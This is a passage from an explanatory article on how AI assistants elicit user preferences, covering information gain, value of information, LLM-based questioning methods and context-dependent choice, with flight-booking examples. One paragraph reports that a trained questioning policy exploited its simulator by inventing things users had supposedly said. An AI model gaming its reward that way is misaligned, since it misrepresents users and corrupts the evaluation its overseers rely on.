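| Price-minded | 0.05 | 0.917 | 0.41 | 0.943 | 0.32 |
| Time-minded | 0.64 | 0.057 | 0.32 | 0.310 | 0.89 |
| Balanced | 0.31 | 0.450 | 0.99 | 0.731 | 0.84 |

The assistant then averages over the types, using the unrounded posterior (0.053, 0.641 and 0.307). For query one, this gives a probability of 0.223 that the traveller picks the cheaper flight, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.77 bits. The entropies within each type average 0.53 bits. The information gain is the difference, about 0.24 bits. For query two, the probability is 0.473, the two entropies are 1.00 and 0.85 bits, and the gain is about 0.15 bits.

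So query one teaches the assistant more, even though its answer is easier to predict. In query two, most of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the traveller's choice, because a time-minded traveller gains only 0.2 from the faster flight and would pick the slower one nearly a third of the time.

### When an answer is worth having

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the user as equally important. An assistant that has to book a flight cares only about the uncertainty that affects which flight to book. The *value of information*, a concept from classical decision theory, measures how much better the agent expects its decision to be after hearing the answer:

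$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q) \, \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid y] \; - \; \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

The first term is the expected reward of the best action after the user answers, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the expected reward of the best action *a* under the current posterior. If the agent would take the same action whatever the user said, the two terms are equal and the question has no value.

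Suppose the assistant must book one of the original three flights. Flight 2 has an expected reward of 0.78, Flight 3 has 0.52 and Flight 1 has 0.34. The most surprising answer to either query would be picking the cheaper flight in query one. Even then, Flight 2 would have a higher expected reward than Flight 1, at 0.58 compared with 0.57. The assistant would book Flight 2 after any answer, so both queries have a value of zero.

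The next trip offered a cheap flight scoring 0.9 and 0.6 and an expensive one scoring 0.1 and 0.7. The assistant was going to book the cheap one, with an expected reward of 0.66 against 0.58. Query one still has no value, because even if the traveller picks the faster flight in it, the expensive booking's expected reward remains 0.003 below the cheap one's. In query two, the traveller picks the faster flight with probability 0.53, and that answer would put the expensive booking 0.024 ahead. Query two is therefore worth 0.53 × 0.024, or about 0.013.

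Query two provides less information about the traveller than query one, but it is the only one that could improve the booking. The booking depends mainly on whether the traveller is time-minded or balanced. A balanced traveller picks the faster flight 55% of the time in query one but only 27% of the time in query two, so picking it in query two is much stronger evidence that the traveller is time-minded. Much of the information from query one comes from the traveller picking the slower flight, which would only confirm the cheap booking.

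Information gain is still a reasonable measure when an assistant will book many unknown trips for the same traveller. The assistant can't calculate the value of an answer for each trip, so it can instead try to learn as much as possible about the traveller. For a single booking, the value of information is the better guide.

### Questions that people can answer

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed an earlier rule, *volume removal*, in 2017. Each answer lowers the weight of the reward functions that made it unlikely, and the agent picks the question that should remove the most total weight. In practice, this favors questions whose answers are close to equally likely under the agent's current posterior. A question's score is one minus the sum of its squared answer probabilities. Query one scores 0.347 and query two scores 0.498, so the agent would choose query two.

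Bıyık and colleagues proved that the rule has a flaw. A question offering two identical flights scores 0.5, the highest possible, because the traveller is equally likely to pick either, but the assistant would learn nothing from the answer. Information gain gives the same question a score of zero.

Near-identical options cause the same problem in practice. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car that has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would split the range in half, but the owner can't tell the difference. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this without a special rule, because the formula already accounts for the user's own uncertainty.

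Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on simulated users in four control tasks, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. Information gain learned the users' reward functions faster in all four. Letting users answer "about equal" helped volume removal a lot, but it still learned more slowly. They then tested both methods with real people, 15 on the driving and tossing tasks and 12 with a physical one-armed Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from their information-gain answers.

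These groups are small, but the result fits the theory well. It depends on the choice model, though, because the agent uses the assumed β and reward features to predict which questions are easy. A question it predicts will be easy may still confuse someone who compares the options on a feature the model lacks.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

A demonstration gives the agent a rough idea of the whole task, which it can then refine with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues combined the two by using demonstrations to form an initial posterior, then using that posterior to choose comparisons.

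In simulation, an agent given one demonstration needed 10 comparisons to reach a certain level of accuracy. Without the demonstration, reaching that level took 30 comparisons in driving, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 with a Fetch robot arm. More demonstrations didn't always help. On the Fetch task, three gave worse results than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations there. An agent that relies on several poor demonstrations becomes confident about the wrong reward function, which the comparisons then have to correct.

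They also ran a study with 15 people and a physical Fetch robot, which had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because the two methods had learned about equally well with them in simulation. Participants rated the robot trained with comparisons as significantly better at the task, and they preferred training it that way. The robot trained only on demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, and it sometimes didn't even reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer than in training.

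However, people did not find the combined method easier. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, and several people complained about the wait. This study also used volume removal to choose the comparisons, so it supports mixing the two kinds of evidence but did not test information gain.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that asking for demonstrations before asking questions is at least as informative as the reverse order. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the user gives it, but the agent can choose more informative questions after seeing one. The argument is sound for one question. For a longer series, it requires that the questions chosen after the demonstration provide at least as much information in total as those chosen without it, and picking the best question one at a time doesn't guarantee this. In their simulations, the order made a consistent but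 small difference, and having the demonstration at all made a larger one.

### Asking while the user is in the situation

People may find it easier to judge a room's temperature while sitting in it than when asked in summer about January. Perrault and Boutilier model this as *experiential elicitation*, in which both the effort of answering a question and the error in the answer depend on what the user has recently experienced.

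Their example is an agent that controls a home's heating and cooling as electricity prices change. It can ask how much money the user would have to save to accept the home being one degree warmer for an hour in the current conditions. They assume that a question is harder to answer when the two states being compared are nearly the same, differ in many ways, or are far from anything the user has felt recently. Every question also places a minimum burden on the user because it interrupts them.

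These assumptions make asking and acting hard to separate, because an agent may need to put the user in a situation before it can ask a useful question about that situation. Perrault and Boutilier show that, in the worst case, an agent that never goes out of its way to do this performs arbitrarily worse than one that does.

They tested the idea with simulated users and real weather and price data from Austin, Texas, over 1,000 hours. Each hour, the agent considered one question comparing the likely results of its two best actions, and asked it only if its expected value was higher than its cost. It asked about 180 questions on average and earned a total reward of $892 after subtracting the cost of the questions. An agent that asked every hour earned only $664, because its questions cost $348, compared with $58 for the selective agent. An agent that asked every hour until it reached 200 questions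 earned $861. When earlier rewards counted for more, the selective agent did about a fifth better than the 200-question agent, because it spent less on questions at the start.

In a second test, the weather moved from winter to summer and back. The selective agent asked more questions when summer arrived but not when winter returned, because it had already learned the user's winter preferences. The agent with a fixed number of questions had used them all about halfway through the first winter and did badly in summer.

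The results support asking selectively more than they support asking users about conditions while they are experiencing them. All of these agents asked about conditions close to the current ones, and the selective agent's questions cost almost as much on average as the others'. Perrault and Boutilier built the benefit of asking on the spot into their simulated users, a plausible assumption that they did not test on people.

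With this approach, the assistant would ask the traveller about layovers soon after a trip with a long one. It would get a better answer about layovers, but if the traveller is still annoyed, it might get a worse one about how much they matter compared with price.

### Questions in ordinary language

All of these methods need a designer to list the features that matter before the first question. Language models made it possible to ask questions without such a list. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues introduced GATE, which prompts a language model to interview a user and then predict their preferences. It worked in areas as different as news recommendation and moral reasoning, and beat some of the classical methods.

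But a prompted model doesn't keep an explicit posterior, and its questions can be unfocused. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) split the work between GPT-4 and a Bayesian model, giving each the part it did better. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles that a reader might care about. The Bayesian model chose the pair of options with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turned the pair into a readable question with example articles. The Bayesian model then used the answer to update its posterior.

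About 40 people used each version of the system. They answered as many questions as they could in five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The combined system's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of the alternatives. The language model made worse predictions than the Bayesian model from the same answers, and the comparisons it chose produced less useful answers. People who read the raw feature lists also gave worse answers, so the wording of the questions mattered as well as the choice of question.

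Open-ended questions did far better than comparisons when the language model made the predictions. The Bayesian model predicted better but could not use free-form answers, so Handa and colleagues had to give up those richer answers to use it. One person who answered open-ended questions complained that the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda", and another complained that it kept repeating the same question.

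#### The 2026 methods

Later models still have this problem. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, cite a large evaluation in which 29% of frontier models' attempts to ask about preferences led to a response that fit the user worse than a generic one. They study the *cold start*, in which the assistant has no history with the user. For example, someone asking about back pain might be a physical therapist or a patient, and the best answer for one is a poor answer for the other.

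The CAPE method first learns from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences go together. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it infers that they probably want formal definitions and asks about that next. After five questions, it predicts all of the user's preferences, including those it never asked about, and a separate language model writes the response.

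Bose and colleagues tested this on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions with simulated users, each of whom cared about two to four criteria. The main comparison was with an 8-billion-parameter language model that had learned what to ask through reinforcement learning, with a reward only at the end of the conversation. Another baseline asked nothing and assumed that every user had average preferences. On their scale, 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences:

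| Domain | Average preferences, no questions | Trained policy, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

CAPE averaged 80.8 with five well-chosen questions, and the trained policy averaged 68.5. Assuming average preferences, without asking any questions, gave 75.5, about five points below CAPE, and beat the trained policy in three of the four domains.

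Most of that improvement came from the learned connections between preferences. Without them, CAPE performed about the same as the no-question baseline, no matter how many questions it asked. When it chose questions at random instead of adaptively, it needed only about one more question per user.

CAPE always asks five questions, but in *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide how many to ask. A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, simulates the possible answers to a question, and calculates the question's value. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. The baselines asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions,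 followed a prompt to ask when needed, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

The method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the baselines for each condition. In guessing games that mixed animals and diseases, with a small penalty for each question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 using the method and 11.49 using the best confidence threshold. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, so the agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the threshold method had stopped.

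It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.10 per question, it scored 1.38, while the best baseline scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities would not score below 0 on average, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much it would learn from asking. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for animals.

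*Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain to train a language model that recommends films. The model produces several lists of recommendations before and after each exchange with the user, and the reward is the drop in entropy, which measures how much less the lists vary after the exchange. This reward captures uncertainty about what to recommend rather than uncertainty about the user, which brings it closer to the value of information.

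The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model, trained on two sets of film conversations and tested on simulated users for up to five turns. They compared the entropy reward with an existing reward that combined finding the right film with another model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. On the first set, the model found the film the user wanted in 21.5% of conversations before training, 26.6% after training with the existing reward, and 27.9% after training with the entropy reward. On the second set, the figures were 25.4%, 30.0% and up to 32.8%. Compared with the existing reward, the entropy reward reduced the number of turns needed only slightly, from 3.12 to about 3.06 on the first set and from 2.86 to about 2.75 on the second.

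An advantage of the entropy reward is that we can compute it without knowing which film was right. But an assistant can therefore earn it by becoming confident about the wrong film. Bai and colleagues point to evidence that lower uncertainty goes with better recommendations, which is reassuring unless the model is trained so hard that this stops being true.

### An explicit posterior or a trained policy

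Bose and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence on whether to calculate questions from an explicit posterior or train a policy to ask them. The trained policy's questions depended little on users' answers. On mathematics, it asked every user the same questions whatever they answered. In the other domains, different answers to the same question led to different follow-ups only 21–28% of the time, compared with 43–62% for CAPE.

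They attribute this to the reward. A single score after five questions doesn't show which question helped, and the number of possible question sequences grows exponentially with their length. CAPE learned from the same profiles but had a separate label for every preference, and it needed only about 12,000 parameters.

The trained policy also learned to exploit the simulator. When the simulated users were more talkative, it made up things they had supposedly said earlier, and the simulator accepted them. An agent that calculates its questions from recorded answers cannot do this.

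Still, the test favoured CAPE's approach, because every question came from a fixed list of criteria and complete profiles from other people were available for training. A designer who has both should probably use them. But many users will want things that aren't on any list, and a model that can ask "What are you hoping to get out of this trip?" can find out about them. Bai and colleagues improved results by scoring individual turns, which suggests that some of the trained policy's trouble came from being rewarded only at the end. Nobody has yet compared a policy rewarded turn by turn with CAPE on the same task.

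Handa and colleagues' division of labour looks like the best compromise for now. The language model suggests features and writes the questions, while a separate posterior records what the agent has learned. The designer can inspect that posterior to see why the agent asked each question. In most of these 2026 experiments, though, the users were simulated by language models. Simulated users answer patiently and consistently, so any method of questioning looks better than it would with people.

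### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to stop when no question's benefit exceeds the burden of answering it. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is the right rule when the benefit is information gain. The information in different answers overlaps, so a question is never expected to be more informative later than it is now. Therefore, if no single question is worth the burden, no series of questions is either.

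This isn't true of the value of information. For the traveller's next trip, query one was worth nothing because no answer to it could change the booking. Asking it twice, using two routes with the same scores, would be worth about 0.024, because the assistant would switch to the expensive booking if the traveller picked the faster flight both times. At a cost of 0.01 each, asking both questions is worthwhile, but an agent that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first. This is why Boutilier planned questions as a sequence in his earlier model. Dong and colleagues' method and Perrault and Boutilier's method both look one question ahead.

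Stopping by information gain has the opposite fault. With the original three flights, the assistant could keep asking about the traveller's preferences even though it would book Flight 2 whatever the answers. The designer also has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the user's time, and there is no natural way to convert between the two. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the weight given to the user's time on 100 simulated users, then tested the rule on another 100. The rule stopped close to the best point, but a designer can't tune it this way on real users whose reward functions are unknown.

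The burden a question places on the user is harder to estimate than these rules imply. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first, and a question that interrupts a meeting is more disruptive than one that arrives while the user is already choosing a flight. Questions can also affect what the user thinks of the agent. Bıyık and colleagues mention later research in which questions chosen for information gain made people think the robot hadn't understood what they had already taught it.

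For the next trip, the assistant should ask query two if the burden of answering is 0.01 for the traveller, and book the cheap flight without asking if it is 0.02. How busy the traveller is could easily make that much difference, so an assistant should at least let them skip the question.

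## How contextual preferences differ from fixed ones

In every calculation so far, we have assumed that the traveller is the same type of person on every trip. The assistant didn't know the type, but it treated each answer as evidence about one fixed set of weights. This is a *fixed preference*, where one reward function *r*(*x*) scores each option *x* in every context. With a *contextual preference*, the score *r*(*x*, *z*) also depends on the context *z*, which includes circumstances such as who pays but not the options' own features.

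A context can change how strongly the user prefers an option without changing which option they prefer. Suppose an hour is worth €80 to the traveller on business trips and €35 on personal trips, which they pay for themselves. They prefer flight B to flight A on both, by €200 on business trips and by €20 on personal ones. They would value flights C and D equally if an hour were worth €60, so the same change in context reverses their preference from D on business trips to C on personal ones. An agent therefore can't ignore context just because the user has so far made the same choices in every context.

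### What a fixed preference rules out

If the traveller has a fixed preference and never makes mistakes, removing a flight they didn't choose cannot change their choice. Someone who picks Flight 2 from three flights must still pick it after Flight 1 sells out. Economists call this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) defines it as the requirement that a person who chooses an option from a set also chooses it from every smaller set that contains that option. A single ranking of the options, as the agent has described them, can explain all of a person's choices if and only if those choices meet this condition.

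The exponential choice model implies a version of the same condition for people who make mistakes. The probabilities of any two options share the same denominator, so their ratio depends only on the difference in reward, whatever other options are available. With β = 4, a balanced traveller who sees only Flights 1 and 2 picks them 45% and 55% of the time. If the assistant adds Flight 3, these figures fall to 31% and 38%, and the other 31% goes to Flight 3. The ratio between Flights 1 and 2 stays the same, so Flight 3 takes an equal proportion of choices from each.

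This can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose another airline lists a flight with the same price and duration as Flight 1. Under the model, the balanced traveller's probability of picking Flight 2 drops from 55% to 38%, even though the new flight only duplicates Flight 1. More plausibly, the copy would take its share from Flight 1. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, report general agreement that a new product takes more share from products that resemble it. Several choice models already allowed for this, but most of them kept a weaker condition, *regularity*, under which adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Huber and colleagues showed that people's choices violate regularity too.

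### Three business trips and a holiday

Suppose the traveller's employer pays for three trips. The assistant shows the same three flights each time, and the traveller always picks Flight 2. With β = 4, the probability of these three picks is 0.065³, or about 0.0003, for a price-minded traveller, 0.497 for a time-minded one and 0.055 for a balanced one. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives a posterior of 90% for time-minded, 10% for balanced and 0.05% for price-minded.

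The traveller then plans a holiday with their own money and now cares only about price. The assistant books Flight 2, which is worth 0.3 to them, when Flight 1 would have been worth 0.9. Nothing in its calculations indicates the mistake, and no answer to either of the two queries from the previous section would change the booking. The mistake comes from a *hidden context*, a circumstance that affected the user's choices but is missing from the agent's data.

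More data corrects the mistake only slowly. If the traveller overrides the assistant and picks Flight 1 on every trip they pay for, the assistant still keeps booking Flight 2 until the traveller has corrected it four times. After three business trips and three private ones, it assigns a 91% probability to the traveller being balanced, although they aren't balanced on either kind of trip.

An agent that kept a separate estimate for each context would learn from the first correction. It would still get the first private trip wrong, because it would start by treating all three types as equally likely, and Flight 2 has the highest average reward across them (0.60, compared with 0.55 for the others). But its estimate would reflect that uncertainty, and it could calculate that a question was worth asking.

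### Circumstances that change what matters

Researchers use "context dependence" for several things, and an agent shouldn't treat them all alike. In the holiday example, circumstances change what matters to the user. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) mentions a diner who chooses cold salad over hot soup in warm weather and soup over salad in cold weather. If an agent records only the dishes and not the weather, the diner's choices will look inconsistent.

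Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a robot arm in a kitchen. When the stove is off, the arm can pass directly over it, but the hotter the stove gets, the further away the arm should stay. They argue that the user's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, and that the heat changes only how much the distance to the stove matters for safety, which they call the *saliency* of that feature.

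The same description fits the traveller, who may always want to protect their savings, which the fare reduces only when they pay it. This is partly a choice of words, since "cares about price only when paying" predicts the same bookings on these trips. The distinction matters in a new context, such as when the employer offers to pay half the fare. An assistant can then make a sensible guess if it has learned about the savings, but not if it has learned two unrelated rules.

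### Menus that change the choice

The other available options can also be part of the context. In Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another example from Sen's paper, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Neither person is being unreasonable, though both violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

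Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate the two cases. The guest is following a rule that refers to the menu, since nobody can identify "the last apple" without looking in the basket. The person invited to tea cares about the host's character, and the menu is only evidence about it. If they had already known about the cocaine, the offer would not have changed their choice. A traveller might similarly avoid the only flight still listed on a stormy evening, because the cancellations are evidence about the weather.

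Huber and colleagues found an effect that neither explanation seems to cover. They asked 153 business students to choose between options within six categories (cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets), and described each option with two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the first beer, because it costs the same and has a lower rating, but it isn't clearly worse than the second, which costs more.

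People chose a decoy only about 2% of the time, but adding one raised the share of the option that beat it by an average of 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the option was more popular with the decoy than without it, which violates regularity. This became known as the *attraction effect*. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only three points, 56% compared with 53%. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller difference to people repeating their earlier answers.

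The effect has several possible explanations. Adding a beer rated 40 widens the range of quality, which may make the 20-point gap between the other two look smaller. But a decoy rated 30 widens the range further, and such decoys had no greater effect on average. People may also compare options in pairs and choose whichever wins an easy comparison. The experiment did not show which explanation is correct.

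An agent that used the exponential model to interpret the car choices would conclude that students who weren't shown the decoy slightly preferred the rival car and that students who were shown it clearly preferred the other car. Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't help, because the decoy consistently pushes people toward the same car.

In the similar *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when a new option puts it in the middle of the range. Flight 3 lies between Flights 1 and 2 in both price and duration, so a traveller who prefers Flight 2 to Flight 3 might switch to Flight 3 once Flight 1 is on the list. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson, in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993), proposed a model in which the value of an option has two parts. One depends on weights influenced by the background context, such as the options a person has seen before. The other comes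 from comparing the option with each alternative now on offer.

Researchers disagree about whether people who compromise are making a mistake. *Extending Compromise Models* describes one view, that these people are reasoning sensibly because they can infer something about what other buyers want from the range of products on sale. The other view is that compromising is a decision bias. The paper's models predict the compromise effect but do not show which view is correct.

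Marketing researchers have also questioned how much the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. It typically disappears when people taste a drink instead of reading a score for it, or when a photograph shows them the quality of a hotel room. The effect remains a concern for flight-booking assistants, because flight listings give price and duration as numbers, the format in which it does appear.

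### Questions that change the answer

A user's apparent preference between the same options can depend on how the agent asks. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

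If one set of values determined both choices and prices, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. In the first experiment, with 173 students and imaginary money, 127 of them (73%) put the higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Overall, 42.5% of the answers showed this predicted reversal, while in 3.1% people chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether each person might have one true preference and occasionally make mistakes when choosing or pricing, and found that such mistakes alone could not produce these figures. This matters for preference elicitation because the exponential choice model also treats inconsistency as random error around a single preference.

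Their explanation is that people use a different procedure for each task. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little for the bet's other features. The students' selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the riskier bets and seven cents below it for the safer ones. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said he valued a bet differently when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something".

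The finding has held up well. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, reversals became less common but did not go away. They then tested 14 people individually, let them play the bets for money, and had them make each decision three times with reminders of their earlier answers. Six of the 14 reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

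Many psychologists conclude that people often *construct* a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already have. Lichtenstein and Slovic drew the narrower lesson that utilities inferred from either choices or bids "should be regarded with suspicion". The flight-booking assistant could infer different values of *w* for the same traveller from "How much would you pay to save an hour?" and "Which of these two flights would you take?" The heating agent in the previous section relied on pricing questions like the first.

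### Users who change over time

People also change. The traveller may hurt their back and stop tolerating long flights, or have a child and start avoiding late arrivals. The traveller goes back to picking fast flights if the employer pays again, but a back injury may permanently change what they want, even when all other circumstances are the same as before.

In principle, the agent could include the date in the context. But each date occurs only once, so the agent can use past choices to infer today's preferences only if it assumes something about how quickly people change. Perrault and Boutilier add that the agent's arrival can itself alter the user's preferences, in which case earlier choices may be a poor guide.

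### Whether context is only missing description

One could argue that contextual preferences are fixed preferences over badly described options. The guest has one fixed preference about taking an apple when others remain in the basket and another about taking the last one, but the agent has recorded both options as "apple".

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this argument into a general procedure. For each option, the modeller lists every menu that includes it and groups the menus that don't differ in any relevant way. Choosing the option from any menu in a group then counts as a single new option. Taking an apple from a basket of two is the same as taking one from a basket of five, but taking the only apple is a different option. The guest now ranks an apple that leaves others first, nothing second, and the last apple third, and this single ranking explains both choices. Bhattacharyya and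 colleagues prove that redescribing options this way never makes consistent choices inconsistent, and can restore consistency where it was missing.

Other kinds of context work the same way. The reward *r*(*x*, *z*) is a fixed function over pairs of options and contexts. In a Markov decision process, the designer would make "who pays" part of the state. This correctly explains the three business trips, because the traveller followed a stable rule all along and the assistant's data lacked one piece of information.

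However, redescription can explain any behaviour. If the modeller treats every menu as different, no redescribed option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that violating the consistency conditions then becomes logically impossible, and that the conditions therefore provide no information about the person.

Kalai and colleagues make a similar point by counting the rankings needed to explain someone's choices when the ranking can vary with the menu. With *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough, and as *N* grows, almost every possible pattern of choices needs that many. They discuss an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, and the explanation is believable because frog's legs suggest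 a good kitchen. An explanation that needs nearly as many rankings as there are options does little more than restate the choices.

If the reward can differ in any way between contexts, a learning agent can't use a user's choices on business trips, however many it has seen, to predict their choices on a holiday. Five yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the employer pays and whether children are coming, already make 32 contexts, and the agent needs separate evidence for each. To predict anything in a new context, the agent has to assume that the context resembles some of the old ones.

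#### Sen's objection

Sen argued that this assumption can't come from the choices alone, because nobody can determine whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest looks inconsistent until we know about their manners. Redescribing the options doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide that it matters whether an apple is the last one but not whether it is on the left of the basket. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this and say that their own procedure doesn't weaken Sen's argument.

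Kalai and colleagues also agree with Sen, and one of their results illustrates why. Suppose a diner always orders the second-cheapest wine. A modeller who knows nothing about wine and looks for the fewest rankings that explain the diner's choices needs three for a list of eight wines. A modeller who knows that the diner considers the cheapest wine undrinkable can explain every choice with a single ranking that takes quality into account.

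Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile Sen's point with the standard theory by removing the options that a norm forbids before testing for consistency. If manners forbid taking the last apple, the guest's only permissible choice was to take nothing, so that choice doesn't reveal whether they like apples. For a learning agent, this means correcting the choice set. If the employer won't pay for fares above €300, a traveller who books flight A at €200 instead of flight B at €320 has not shown that their time is worth less than €30 an hour.

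Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't had one for five years may take the last one. The traveller might likewise offer to pay the extra €20 themselves. An agent would therefore usually do better to model a norm as a penalty for choosing an option than to remove the option altogether, though it has to know about the norm in either case.

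### What to respect and what to discount

An agent should generally respect changes in preference that come from circumstances. If a user wants the robot to keep away from the stove when it is hot, the agent should not average that out as an error. But circumstances can also make people choose badly. A tired traveller who takes the first flight on the list probably doesn't want the assistant to book that way whenever they are tired. One reasonable test is whether the user, thinking calmly about both situations, would still want the agent to treat them differently. The agent may have to ask, since poor choices can vary with context as regularly as real preferences do.

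An agent has good reason to respect the menu's influence on a choice when the other options affect the outcome or provide information about it. The guest really would be rude to take the last apple, and the unexpected offer really is evidence about the host. A decoy's influence is harder to defend, because once the traveller is on the plane, it makes no difference to them which worse flight was also on the list. Sellers can also use decoys to influence buyers. Huber and colleagues suggest that a shop could sell more of its $150 jackets by displaying one at $250. An agent that took such purchases at face value would mistake the shop's influence for the user's taste.

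If people construct their preferences, there may be no decoy-free preference for the agent to recover. This could be true when the user is close to indifferent, but then booking either option does little harm. Either way, lowering β doesn't adequately correct for the decoy, because it allows for more random mistakes and the decoy's effect isn't random. Leaving clearly inferior options out of the questions works better, as does varying which option the decoy favours so that the effects roughly cancel.

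In a preference reversal, at least one of the two answers must misrepresent what the user would get from a bet, since the bet is the same however the experimenter asks about it. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the people whose preferences had reversed in the real-money experiment and urged them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the interviewer showed how someone could exploit their answers to take points from them repeatedly. Two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. The interviewers pushed hard, so the nine who changed may not all have discovered what they really wanted. Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call the behaviour irrational, arguing that rough methods save effort and may usually give good enough results.

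Every way of asking affects the answer, so the agent has no undistorted answer to keep. If it has to choose between flights, asking the user to compare flights is closer to that decision than asking for a price per hour. It can still ask for a price as a check. If the two answers conflict, the agent should become less certain of *w*, because averaging them would hide the difference.

When the user has changed, their newer choices should normally count for more, because the agent serves the user as they are now. But a recent choice may reflect a mood, and the user may still endorse the plan behind an older one. For example, a traveller who decided in January to save for a house might book an expensive flight in June because they changed their mind or because they gave in to temptation, and the agent cannot tell which from the booking alone.

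## Learning preferences that vary with context and between users

After three business trips, the assistant has to decide how much weight to give those bookings when it books the traveller's holiday. A single model for every context gives them the same weight as holiday bookings, whereas a separate model for each context ignores them. Partial sharing between contexts gives them some weight, but less than a holiday booking would get.

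### How much to share

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the traveller wants the same things on holiday as on business, and otherwise knows nothing about their holiday preferences. Its probabilities for the first private trip are then

$$P(\text{type on holiday}) = s \, P(\text{type on business} \mid \text{picks}) + (1 - s) \, \tfrac{1}{3}$$

where *s* is the probability that the two sets of preferences are the same, here 0.5. For the time-minded type, this gives 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.62. The table compares the three designs when the traveller actually cares only about price on holiday. "Query one" is the earlier choice between a flight scoring 0.9 for cheapness and 0.2 for shortness and one scoring 0.3 and 0.9, which the assistant now asks about the holiday.

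| Design | Price-minded | Time-minded | Balanced | Value of query one | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all contexts | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 4 |
| Partial sharing | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Separate models | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1 |

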